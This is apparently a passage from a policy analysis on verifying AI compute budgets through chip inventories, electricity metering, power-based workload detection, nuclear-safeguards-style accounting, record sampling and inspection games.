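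Chip sales give more complete information. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing capacity at over 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs many simulations with different assumptions and publishes the 5th and 95th percentiles as its range. Some of the evidence is thin, especially for how Nvidia's chips were divided among the largest cloud companies before 2024. Epoch AI lists a significant minority of the chips under "Other", and its data do not show which country each chip is in.

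Chip ownership also differs from chip use. Epoch AI's ownership data attributes rented chips to the cloud company, while *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, also from Epoch AI, covers the developers that run them. A regulator that added the two datasets would count most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing twice.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It estimates smuggling separately, by two methods. The first uses indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips left legal supply chains, and gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second uses reports on the Chinese grey market to estimate how many arrived, and gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The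 range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI puts it between 10 and 80 percent.

The median is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. That is well above the January figure, perhaps because the two totals run to different dates. If inspectors tracked 98.5 percent of that stock, as Plan A envisages, they would miss 330,000 H100-equivalents, half the number that smugglers alone may have brought into China. To meet Plan A's target in 2025, inspectors would have had to find at least half of the smuggled chips and nearly all the others.

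Owners of chips smuggled into China might declare them if both governments promised not to punish anyone or confiscate the chips. China would be a party to the agreement, and selling these chips is not illegal there. The chips already smuggled will also matter less as the world's stock grows. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and smuggling stops, those 660,000 H100-equivalents would fall below 1 percent of the total within a year. But smuggling has been increasing. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about three times its estimate for 2024.

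Chips made outside the agreement are a longer-term problem. Huawei sells most of its AI chips in mainland China, so foreign customs officials have no record of them. Inspectors would need to count such chips at the factory, which requires the government's cooperation. Plan A assumes untrackable computing would take about ten years to become feasible, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). *Article V* of the draft treaty acknowledges that a country might deliberately undermine its own inventory, and relies on intelligence agencies and challenge inspections to find secret projects. *Article VII* would allow continuous monitoring at declared sites, including inspectors, cameras and reruns of declared work.

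An American developer under a domestic budget would find it hard to build a secret chip factory, but it could rent chips abroad through an affiliate or an intermediary. A foreign cloud company might have no duty to report the rental to US regulators. The budget law could require the developer to declare all the computing its group uses worldwide, and auditors could look for foreign cloud bills in the group's accounts. Auditors would depend largely on whistleblowers to find computing that appears in nobody's accounts. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers could include employees of other companies in the supply chain, who may know about an undeclared data center even if the developer's own staff keep quiet.

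## Checking declared use against electricity

A chip inventory shows how many chips a developer has, but not how many were in use. Electricity records can help show this, because a busy AI chip draws several times as much power as an idle one. They can also reveal chips missing from the inventory, since those use electricity too.

### From the site meter to the chips

A data center's main meter measures electricity for the whole site, including cooling and the losses in transformers and backup batteries. To estimate how much reaches the computers, inspectors use power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every one that reaches the equipment. Each AI chip also needs ordinary processors, memory, fans and network switches, so the calculation has to include its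 share of these:

busy chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per busy chip)

Suppose a site draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW), its PUE is 1.2, and each busy chip with its share of the server uses 1.4 kilowatts (kW). Then

100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 1.4 kW) ≈ 59,500 chips

If the meter read 2 percent too low, the site could be running about 1,200 more chips, or some 10 million extra chip-hours a year. Errors in the other two numbers can matter more.

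| Error | Chips the calculation would miss |
|---|---|
| The meter reads 2 percent low | 1,200 |
| The PUE is 1.15, not 1.2 | 2,600 |
| A busy chip uses 1.3 kW, not 1.4 kW | 4,600 |
| All three | 8,700 |

PUE is easy to get slightly wrong. It usually rises in hot weather, so a yearly average can mislead inspectors who check a single month. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing equipment makes up as much as 90 percent of a site's load, or a PUE of about 1.1. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) notes that the fans inside a server count as computing equipment in practice. If a developer replaced them with pumps elsewhere in the building, its PUE would rise even though its chips did the same work. Inspectors can avoid both problems by metering the circuits that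 feed the racks.

Idle chips complicate the calculation because they still draw some power. Vercellino and colleagues tested servers that each had four H100s and two ordinary processors. Adding up their measurements for the separate components gives about 420 watts when idle and 3,460 watts under stress tests, so an idle server took 12 percent of full power. At that ratio, an idle chip at the 100 MW site would draw 0.17 kW. If the inventory listed 70,000 chips there, then

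83,300 kW = 1.4 × busy chips + 0.17 × (70,000 − busy chips)

which gives about 58,100 busy chips and 11,900 idle ones. Ignoring the idle draw would overstate the busy chips by about 1,400.

The same arithmetic can expose undeclared chips. If the site had registered only 50,000, it would draw 84 MW with all of them busy. A reading of 100 MW would leave 16 MW for the developer to explain, enough to run another 9,500 chips. The test is weaker if many registered chips are idle, because hidden chips could then use the spare power without pushing the site above 84 MW.

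### What AI servers draw

Power measurements exist for several generations of chip, but they cover different parts of the server. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured single A100s, which Nvidia introduced before the H100, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives measurements of an H100 generating text and projects them to the newer B200. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, a recent Nvidia system with 72 AI chips, draws 190 to 230 kW.

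| Hardware and activity | Watts per AI chip | What the figure includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, idle | 63 to 96 | Chip | Kimpson and colleagues |
| H100, idle | 105 | Chip and share of processors | Vercellino and colleagues |
| H100, stress test | 865 | Chip and share of processors | Vercellino and colleagues |
| H100, demanding training | Up to 970 on average | Chip and share of server | Newkirk and colleagues |
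| H100, answering 1 request | 300 | Chip | *The 1/W Law* |
| H100, answering 128 requests | 600 | Chip | *The 1/W Law* |
| B200, answering 128 requests | 860 (projected) | Chip | *The 1/W Law* |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, in use | 2,600 to 3,200 | Chip and share of rack | *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* |

Manufacturers' power ratings are a poor substitute for measurements. The eight-chip H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied have a rated maximum of 10.2 kW, but even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76 percent of that. If a data center drew 100 MW with a PUE of 1.2, an inspector who used the rating would estimate that it was running about 65,000 H100s, when 86,000 could be in training. Newkirk and colleagues predicted a server's power more accurately from the amount of arithmetic it did. Their average error was 11.4 percent, compared with 27 to 37 percent for methods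 that start from the rating. That error would still be about 6,800 chips in the first example, although errors for different jobs would partly cancel out.

Power also varies within a job. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image model on 64 H100s, the combined draw of the chips and processors varied between about 12 and 48 kW, or 190 to 750 watts per chip. A brief dip is therefore weak evidence that a chip was idle. Idle power also varies. The lowest idle A100 reading came from a cold chip with no program loaded, and the highest came just after heavy computation.

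Inspectors also need to know which chips a site contains. The power that supports 86,000 H100s in training would run only 26,000 to 32,000 Vera Rubin chips, each far more capable. A developer that replaced its H100s with Vera Rubin chips could greatly increase its computing without using more electricity.

### Power limits and batching

Even an accurate count of busy chips does not show how much computation they did. The energy a chip needs for an operation rises with the square of its voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that operators can vary the voltage by about 10 percent either way, so the same operation can take (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5 times as much energy at the highest voltage as at the lowest. An operator could therefore do more computation with the same electricity by running more chips at a lower speed and voltage.

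Operators have ordinary commercial reasons to cap power. Vercellino and colleagues describe an earlier system, POLCA, that manages power caps in inference clusters and raised effective capacity by about 30 percent with minimal slowing. A power cap might slow research agents especially little, because memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, usually limits text generation.

Batching weakens the link between energy and output much further. According to measurements in *The 1/W Law*, an H100 draws only twice as much power when serving 128 simultaneous requests as when serving one. If batching didn't slow each request, the chip would produce 64 times as much text for the same energy. Large batches do run more slowly, so the real gain is smaller, but a developer could still multiply its agents' output with little change in its power record.

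The developer could also add agents' requests to batches that serve customers. The number of busy chips would not change. The developer would have to divide each chip-hour between the two uses in its accounts, and no one could check that division with a power meter.

### Where the power data come from

| Source | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | All power the site takes from the grid | Misses on-site generation and combines all tenants |
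| Meters on the feeds to racks | Computing equipment only | Inspectors have to install or seal them |
| Sensors in the chips | Each chip separately | The operator controls the software that reads them |
| Generator and fuel records | Power made on site | Generators' efficiency varies |
| Satellite images and permits | The size of the power and cooling equipment | They show capacity, not use |

Utility records are the easiest to obtain, and the utility has no reason to understate what it sold. But developers increasingly generate some of their own power. If the 100 MW site bought 70 MW from the grid and generated the other 30 MW with gas turbines, an inspector using only its utility bill would estimate 41,700 busy chips instead of 59,500. With the pipeline company's records, the inspector could roughly estimate the missing electricity from the gas the site bought. At 40 percent efficiency,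 the turbines would burn 75 MW of gas to generate 30 MW of electricity.

A large cloud site may also serve dozens of companies through one utility connection, and only meters nearer the racks could separate their electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors fit trusted power sensors to existing data centers and secure the sensors against tampering. Its list of unsolved problems includes designing and manufacturing suitable sensors and predicting how much power a declared job should use.

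The sensors already inside chips are more detailed but less trustworthy. According to Vercellino and colleagues, Nvidia's documentation suggests an error of about 5 percent. Random errors would largely cancel across thousands of chips, but a shared calibration error would not. A dishonest operator could also replay old readings from an authorised job.

Outsiders without access to a site can only estimate its power. Epoch AI does this for large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements, partly by examining the cooling equipment. Such estimates can show that a large site exists and roughly how many chips it could support, but not whether the chips are busy, because the building looks much the same when they are idle. Converting power to chips adds uncertainty, as Epoch's wide range for OpenAI's fleet illustrates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats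 satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, which seems right for a budget that may depend on a few thousand chips.

### How much a dishonest operator could hide

A power record is weaker evidence about operations than about busy chips. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use,

total energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

An inspector can measure the total but none of the terms on the right of the equation. On an A100, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of differences in number precision. Even when every number had 16 bits, energy per operation varied by a factor of two. An operator could do its declared work with less energy than inspectors expected and use the difference for hidden work.

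Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a total-energy reading could fail to rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the chip could do at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work at lower precision can run faster. It is a cautious upper limit, and a real operator may be unable to reach it. In a test with matched energy totals, a dishonest run included hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

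Inspectors can lower the limit if they know more. Each row below adds a condition to those above it.

| What inspectors know or can assume | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the precision of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and data movement, and the energy the declared work takes when they rerun it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two typical pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
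| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second condition is hard to meet because nobody can yet reliably observe a chip's clock speed from outside. If that condition is not met, rerunning the work would leave the limit at about 1. The last two conditions are assumptions about what the operator is hiding. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to a whole data center. If the lowest fraction did apply to the invented developer's fleet, it would equal 5,900 of the 100,000 chips, more than half of what a 10 percent research cap allows.

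These results are a bigger problem for a budget in FLOP than for one in chip-hours. A chip-hour budget depends on whether a chip was working, and an H100 answering even one request draws about four times its idle power. The operator would find it hard to pass that chip off as idle if inspectors metered its server separately.

### Recognising workloads from power

Some researchers have tried to identify what a chip is doing from the pattern of its power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings with 17 open models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was distinguishable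 mainly because the chip periodically updates the model's weights, which draws less power than the calculations before it.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of making training look like inference, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each method with a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the methods and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98 percent. They report that Rahman and Tajdari, who used readings taken about once a second from the chip's own sensors, averaged 98.2 percent accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise but 42.6 percent on the hardest.

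At an error rate of 3 percent, one round of readings would misclassify 3,000 of the hypothetical developer's chips, so inspectors would have to repeat the readings. The experiment also used a single chip with its own power cables. Many large AI servers use modules that take power through a circuit board, where fitting a sensor would be harder.

A meter for the whole site would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communication among the chips, and power use falls during communication. Inference has no steady rhythm like this. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center's power use and searched for this rhythm in five-minute observations. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of observations without a large run.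 The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records one figure every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent means about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined each day's observations into a single test. Of the eight disguises they simulated, only one hid training in more than a quarter of observations. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of observations, but the daily test still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way, while raising false alarms at about one honest site in a thousand. In a small experiment with real training, that disguise required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

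These results are promising, but the power traces came from a model that nobody has compared with a real site's inference load. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, though inspectors could respond by placing a meter between the battery and the chips. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying work from power alone was "likely difficult" against a cheating state. The newer studies justify more optimism about training, but none has tested a working data center whose operator was trying to deceive inspectors.

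For a research budget, training detection would be most useful on chips that a developer has declared for customer serving, where it would check for hidden training runs without relying on the developer's own network-monitoring software. It would be less useful on research chips, where training is allowed. Regular inference jobs, such as bulk tests of a model, might also produce a rhythm like training's and cause false alarms.

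### Applying the check to a research budget

Suppose all 100,000 of the invented developer's chips are at one site with a PUE of 1.2. Each chip uses 1.4 kW when busy and 0.17 kW when idle. If 90 percent of the chips are busy on average, the site draws about 153 MW. The table shows how several false or incomplete entries in the developer's books would affect that figure.

| What really happened | Chips involved | Change in site power |
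|---|---|---|
| The unexplained 2 percent of hours went to research agents, not idle time | 2,000 | +3.0 MW (1.9 percent) |
| Idle and lost time was 5 percent, not the declared 8 percent | 3,000 | +4.4 MW (2.9 percent) |
| The developer recorded 3.6 million hours of research as customer serving | 5,000 | None |
| Research agents ran on rented chips at another site | Any number | None at this site |

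Inspectors could detect the first two from electricity use, but only if they knew the power of busy chips to within about 2 or 3 percent. They could improve their estimate by having the developer run a known job on every chip for an hour and then leave all the chips idle for another. The idle hour would take up about 0.14 percent of the developer's monthly capacity. The test would measure busy power for only one kind of job, so inspectors would need to repeat it with training and with small and large batches of inference.

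The third entry involves the most chips and can't be detected from electricity use, because a chip uses the same power whether the code it generates is for a customer or for the developer's next model. None of the power studies tried to distinguish inference by who requested it.

The timing of power use can help auditors check whether chips were idle. In the earlier example, customers needed 35,000 chips during the day and 15,000 at night. If the other 20,000 were idle at night, the site's power would fall by about 30 MW. If power stayed level, the developer could not truthfully claim that those chips were idle. They might have been running research agents, serving customers in other time zones or processing large overnight orders, so auditors would have to check customers' invoices for those hours.

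## How much discrepancy to tolerate

Even an honest developer's compute accounts won't balance exactly, because meters, inventories and job records all contain small errors. The regulator therefore has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept. If the limit is too low, it will keep accusing honest developers, but a higher limit gives a dishonest developer more room to run research agents undetected. Nuclear inspectors face the same choice when they measure a plant's plutonium, and they have developed rules for setting the limit.

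### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure countries don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its inspectors compare what a site should contain with what they find there. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

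If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, its book inventory is 105 kg. If inspectors find 104 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg.

Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, so the MUF at a site that stores them should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Plants that process powders and liquids rarely reach zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors can also count a developer's chips, which have serial numbers, so they should look for every missing one. Accounting for chip-hours is more like measuring powder, because the unexplained difference, U, depends on estimates of idle time, restarts and the work each job needed.

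Inspectors describe the usual size of honest errors by their standard deviation, σ. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an honest site's gap will be smaller than σ about two-thirds of the time and smaller than 2σ about 95 percent of the time. The IAEA expects σ to be 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 percent at a waste store. A regulator could estimate σ for data centers by auditing volunteers' books for several months before a cap took effect.

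The agency also has to decide how large a theft matters and how soon it must find out. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The deadline depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts, which the agency puts at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the agency's detection goals as one month for separated plutonium and three months for spent fuel.

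### The 3.3σ rule

Suppose inspectors investigate every gap larger than 1.645σ. They will trouble an honest site 5 percent of the time, because 5 percent of a bell curve lies above that point. If someone has diverted an amount D, the gap will centre on D instead of zero. For inspectors to get an alarm 95 percent of the time, D has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

D = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

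If a developer has a million chips and σ is 1 percent, or 10,000 chips, it would have to divert about 33,000 chips for the whole accounting period before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of an alarm. The table also shows the effect if inspectors raise the threshold so that only 1 percent of honest balances trigger an alarm.

| Chips diverted | Chance of an alarm, with 5 percent false alarms | Chance of an alarm, with 1 percent false alarms |
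|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 13% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 64% | 37% |
| 33,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 95% |

If each OpenAI researcher's agents need 8 to 51 chips at the median rate of use, as estimated earlier, 33,000 chips could run the agents of 650 to 4,100 researchers.

The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips left 2 percent of its chip-hours unexplained. If σ is 1 percent of the total, that gap is 2σ, which would trigger an alarm under the 5 percent rule but not under the 1 percent rule. A diversion of 3.3σ would be about 2.4 million chip-hours a month, a third of what its research agents may use under a 10 percent cap.

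The IAEA generally prefers a low rate of false alarms, such as 1 percent, to limit the number it has to investigate. Lyman argues that it should accept more, as travellers do at airport security, because the consequences of missing a bomb are so severe. With monthly balances, an honest developer would face a false alarm about once every 20 months at a 5 percent rate, and about once every eight years at a 1 percent rate. The 5 percent rate seems better for a research budget, provided that an alarm leads to a closer look at the logs before any fine.

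### Why size makes the problem worse

Because σ is a percentage, the amount that can disappear unnoticed grows with the size of the site, but a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium regardless of the site's size. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed this out in 1990, using Japan's planned Rokkasho plant as an example. In his calculation, which Lyman recounts, a 1 percent error and one balance a year meant that the smallest diversion inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA set 1 percent as the expected error for such plants in the 1970s and still listed it in 2022.

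AI developers have the same problem, and their fleets grow much faster than plutonium plants do. If the developer with a million chips expanded to 10 million and σ stayed at 1 percent, the smallest reliably detectable diversion would rise from 33,000 chips to 330,000.

One reply is that inspectors do not have to rely on accounting alone. The IAEA also uses containment and surveillance, meaning barriers, seals and cameras that reveal whether anyone has moved nuclear material. Cameras at a data center could show whether chips had left, but not what the chips were running, so inspectors would also need something like network taps.

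Another reply is to balance the books more often. A weekly balance at Rokkasho would cover a fifty-second of the year's plutonium, so the smallest detectable loss would fall below 5 kg. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so frequent balances rely on estimates of the material still inside the equipment, and Lyman doubts that these are good enough. In 2001 staff at Britain's Thorp plant described their near-real-time accounting as fully operational. Four years later they discovered that a pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting department noticed the problem first, but only eight months after the leak began.

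A data center can balance its books more easily because its software records jobs continuously. Weekly balances would also expose short diversions. If the developer diverted 33,000 chips for one week, a weekly balance would show all 33,000, while a yearly balance would average them down to about 630.

### Slow diversion

A patient developer could instead divert a little compute in every period, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Suppose the developer with a million chips diverts 5,000 of them all year. Under the 5 percent rule, each monthly balance has a 13 percent chance of causing an alarm, so the chance of at least one alarm in twelve months is about 80 percent. But an honest developer has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm over the same twelve months.

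Inspectors can do better by adding up the monthly gaps. Random errors partly cancel, so after n months the σ of the total is only √n times the monthly σ, while the total diverted is n times the monthly amount. After a year, a test of the total would detect this diversion 54 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Raising the detection rate to 95 percent would take 44 months, and the developer would have used the research long before then.

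Adding up the gaps does not help if the meter makes the same error every month. A developer that knew its meter always read 1 percent low could divert the difference indefinitely. Inspectors would have to find such errors by testing the meter against an independent one.

Avenhaus and Okada model slow diversion as a game in which the violator wants a fixed total and decides how much to take at each stage. The model suits a plutonium thief, who can't make a bomb until he has enough. A developer has more freedom because a few extra hours of research may be useful by themselves, and the developer can stop whenever inspectors seem suspicious.

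An alarm also achieves little if nobody resolves it. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained plutonium had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it had stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled powder. Inspectors wanted to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until a campaign group revealed the discrepancy. According to Lyman, the operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unexplained. A compute budget could avoid such a standoff by setting a deadline for explanations. Any hours above the alarm threshold that the developer still could not explain by then would count as research.

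### Sampling the records

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding the diversion of nuclear material. A diverter can leave the books accurate and hope the loss will look like measurement error, or falsify them to show that nothing is missing. Falsified books balance, so inspectors have to open containers and measure what is inside. Mislabelled research also leaves a developer's compute books balanced, but it creates false entries that inspectors can find.

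If a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors check n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1 percent and n at 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Share of entries that are false | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of entries unless that total is small. The IAEA uses a formula that accounts for the total, and for 1,000 entries of which 10 are false, it gives 259 checks instead of 299.

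Sampling can therefore catch violations far too small for the balance to detect. The invented developer would go from its declared 9.8 percent to its 10 percent cap by using another 144,000 chip-hours a month. That is only a fifth of σ for its fleet, so the balance would almost never reveal the extra use. If the developer hid those hours among its 18 million customer chip-hours, they would make up 0.8 percent of the customer total, and 373 random checks of that total would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

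Inspectors should sample chip-hours at random rather than jobs. Otherwise a developer could put all its hidden research into one enormous job among a million small ones, and a random sample of jobs would probably miss it. The developer also needs to commit to its records before it learns which chip-hours inspectors will pick, as the fingerprints in Cankaya's design would ensure.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If it detects only half of them, inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1 percent of honest entries fail the check because of software faults, 300 checks of an honest developer's books will produce three failures on average, as many as a perfect check would find if 1 percent of the entries were false. Inspectors would then need a slower, more reliable test for each failure, such as rerunning the job.

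### When sampling fails

If a developer leaves a job out of its log, inspectors will miss it however many records they check. Only the balance or an outside record can reveal the gap. A developer might also admit that a job ran but claim to have lost the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors may presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, and suggests that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. A lost record could likewise count as a failed check, with a small allowance for real faults.

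Sampling is also weak at detecting brief violations. If the invented developer ran research agents on its whole fleet for one hour and labelled the work as customer serving, the false entries would cover 100,000 chip-hours, or 0.14 percent of the month. Inspectors would need more than 2,000 checks spread across the whole month for a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry. Missing such a violation matters little for an average monthly budget, since an hour of research adds little to the total, but it matters much more for a rule that a single job can break, such as a ban on running a certain model at all.

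Some evidence disappears before inspectors arrive. The IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an event from how often inspectors look and how long the traces last. If a job's traces last one day and inspectors visit on one random day a month, the inspectors have about a 3 percent chance of seeing them. Developers should therefore have to keep job records for much longer than the interval between inspections.

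### A significant quantity of research compute

Nobody has established how much hidden research compute would be dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, which could serve as a first definition of a dangerous amount. Running 5,000 chips for three months would use about 11 million chip-hours, half of what the invented developer's research agents could use over the same period under a 10 percent cap. A regulator enforcing such a cap would want to detect much smaller amounts.

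It could instead start from the effect on the pace of research. Suppose it regards a 10 percent increase in pace as significant and the pace rises with the square root of research compute, the middle assumption in the earlier calculations. Research compute must then grow by 21 percent, because 1.1² = 1.21. If the developer with a million chips may use 5 percent of them for all its research, the significant quantity is 21 percent of 50,000, or 10,500 chips. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the regulator needs

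σ = 10,500 ÷ 3.29 ≈ 3,200 chips

or 0.32 percent of the fleet, about the accuracy that the IAEA expects at a uranium fuel factory. If the limit were 50 percent of the fleet, a σ of 3.2 percent would be enough. A strict cap therefore requires much more accurate accounts than a loose one, which is awkward for AI Futures Project's floors, since they leave developers only 5 percent.

The tolerable discrepancy would also change over time. If agents needed only a third as much compute each year for the same work, a third as many hidden chips would do the same damage a year later. Fleets are also growing 3.3-fold a year, so the regulator would have to cut σ, as a share of the fleet, about tenfold every year to keep up. Even if the true figure is lower, regulators could not keep improving their measurements at anything like that rate and would have to rely increasingly on sampling.

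Even the official nuclear figure, 8 kg of plutonium, is still disputed after decades of use. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that a one-kiloton weapon needs 1 to 3 kg, depending on the maker's skill. If those estimates are right, the official figure is several times too high. A regulator would have even less basis for choosing a compute figure and should expect to revise it.

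A deadline for detection is easier to set. Inspectors might recover stolen plutonium, but they can't undo the discovery of a better training method, so they would need to find a violation before the developer could use the results to build a new model. With agent use growing as fast as OpenAI's, a yearly balance would be far too slow. A monthly one would match the agency's detection goal for separated plutonium.

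### Penalties and inspection games

A regulator doesn't need a 95 percent chance of detection if a lower chance makes cheating unprofitable. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes this as a game between an inspector and an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. Ideally, the inspector finds a scheme under which the inspectee does best by obeying.

Suppose every alarm leads to a penalty, even a false one, and a cheat keeps what it learned. An honest developer then also risks the penalty, so cheating is unprofitable only if

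(chance of an alarm when cheating − chance of a false alarm) × penalty > gain

If the false alarm rate is 5 percent and the penalty is twice the gain from diverting chips, the chance of an alarm must exceed 55 percent to deter diversion. The developer with a million chips would reach that level by diverting about 18,000. If the penalty were ten times the gain, the chance would only have to exceed 15 percent, which corresponds to diverting about 6,000 chips. If inspectors could also clear honest developers before imposing the penalty, it would deter diversions above about 3,600 chips.

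A government may not be able to make up for poor accounts with enormous fines. In Kirstein's model of doping in sport, where tests are imperfect, heavier punishment did not make athletes more likely to comply, and no punishment could deter doping completely. In simple inspection games, this happens because the inspector also responds to the penalty. If inspections are expensive and heavier fines discourage cheating, the inspector saves money by checking less, until cheating is as attractive as before.

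The inspector can avoid this by promising in advance how often it will check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls such a promise leadership. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspectee obeys for as long as inspections remain. A compute law could therefore fix the rate of random checks, so that the regulator could not quietly reduce it. It should also keep developers from knowing when the year's inspections are over, for instance by drawing new dates every month without an annual limit.

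### Whether catching a state once is enough

If Cankaya is right that a state will cheat only when it expects to stay hidden, inspectors need to catch it only once, so even sparse sampling is effective. If inspectors check one in every 10,000 chip-hours at random, a state could expect to falsify about 10,000 chip-hours before it is first caught, the same as running only 14 chips for a month.

The nuclear record gives reason to doubt that one discrepancy would be enough to establish a violation. Lyman describes discrepancies that stayed open for years because the IAEA was reluctant to call them violations. In 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had received 206 kg less plutonium than the shipments were estimated to contain, a shortfall of about 25 significant quantities that had built up since 1977. It later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay,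 leaving 59 kg unexplained. Nobody has shown that Japan diverted any of it. But if an ally under regular inspection can leave that much plutonium unexplained, a hostile state could probably find excuses for one failed check of a computer log.

Statistics can partly settle how much discrepancy to tolerate. Suppose governments required five confirmed false entries before they acted. If 1 percent of entries were false, inspectors would need about 915 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding five, compared with 300 for finding at least one. Tripling the sample would be worth the effort, because five false entries are much harder to dismiss as a malfunction than one.

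A larger sample would not deter a state that expected to win before anyone could respond. Its leaders might accept being caught afterwards if they believed a few months of hidden research would give them a decisive advantage. The IAEA describes the deterrent effect of its safeguards as "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects better detection to deter more. Cankaya's reasoning is therefore more convincing for small violations, where the gain is modest and a country could lose the whole agreement if it were caught.

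Inspectors could also combine different kinds of evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend this in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where they consider every verification tool imperfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent layers, including security features in the chips, network taps, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, and all six were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95 percent. The real figure would be lower, because a government that controls both the site and its staff can defeat several layers at once. It has much less control over foreign intelligence services, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they got their information. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand what evidence they would accept,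 how many confirmed false entries amount to a violation, and what the other side could then do.
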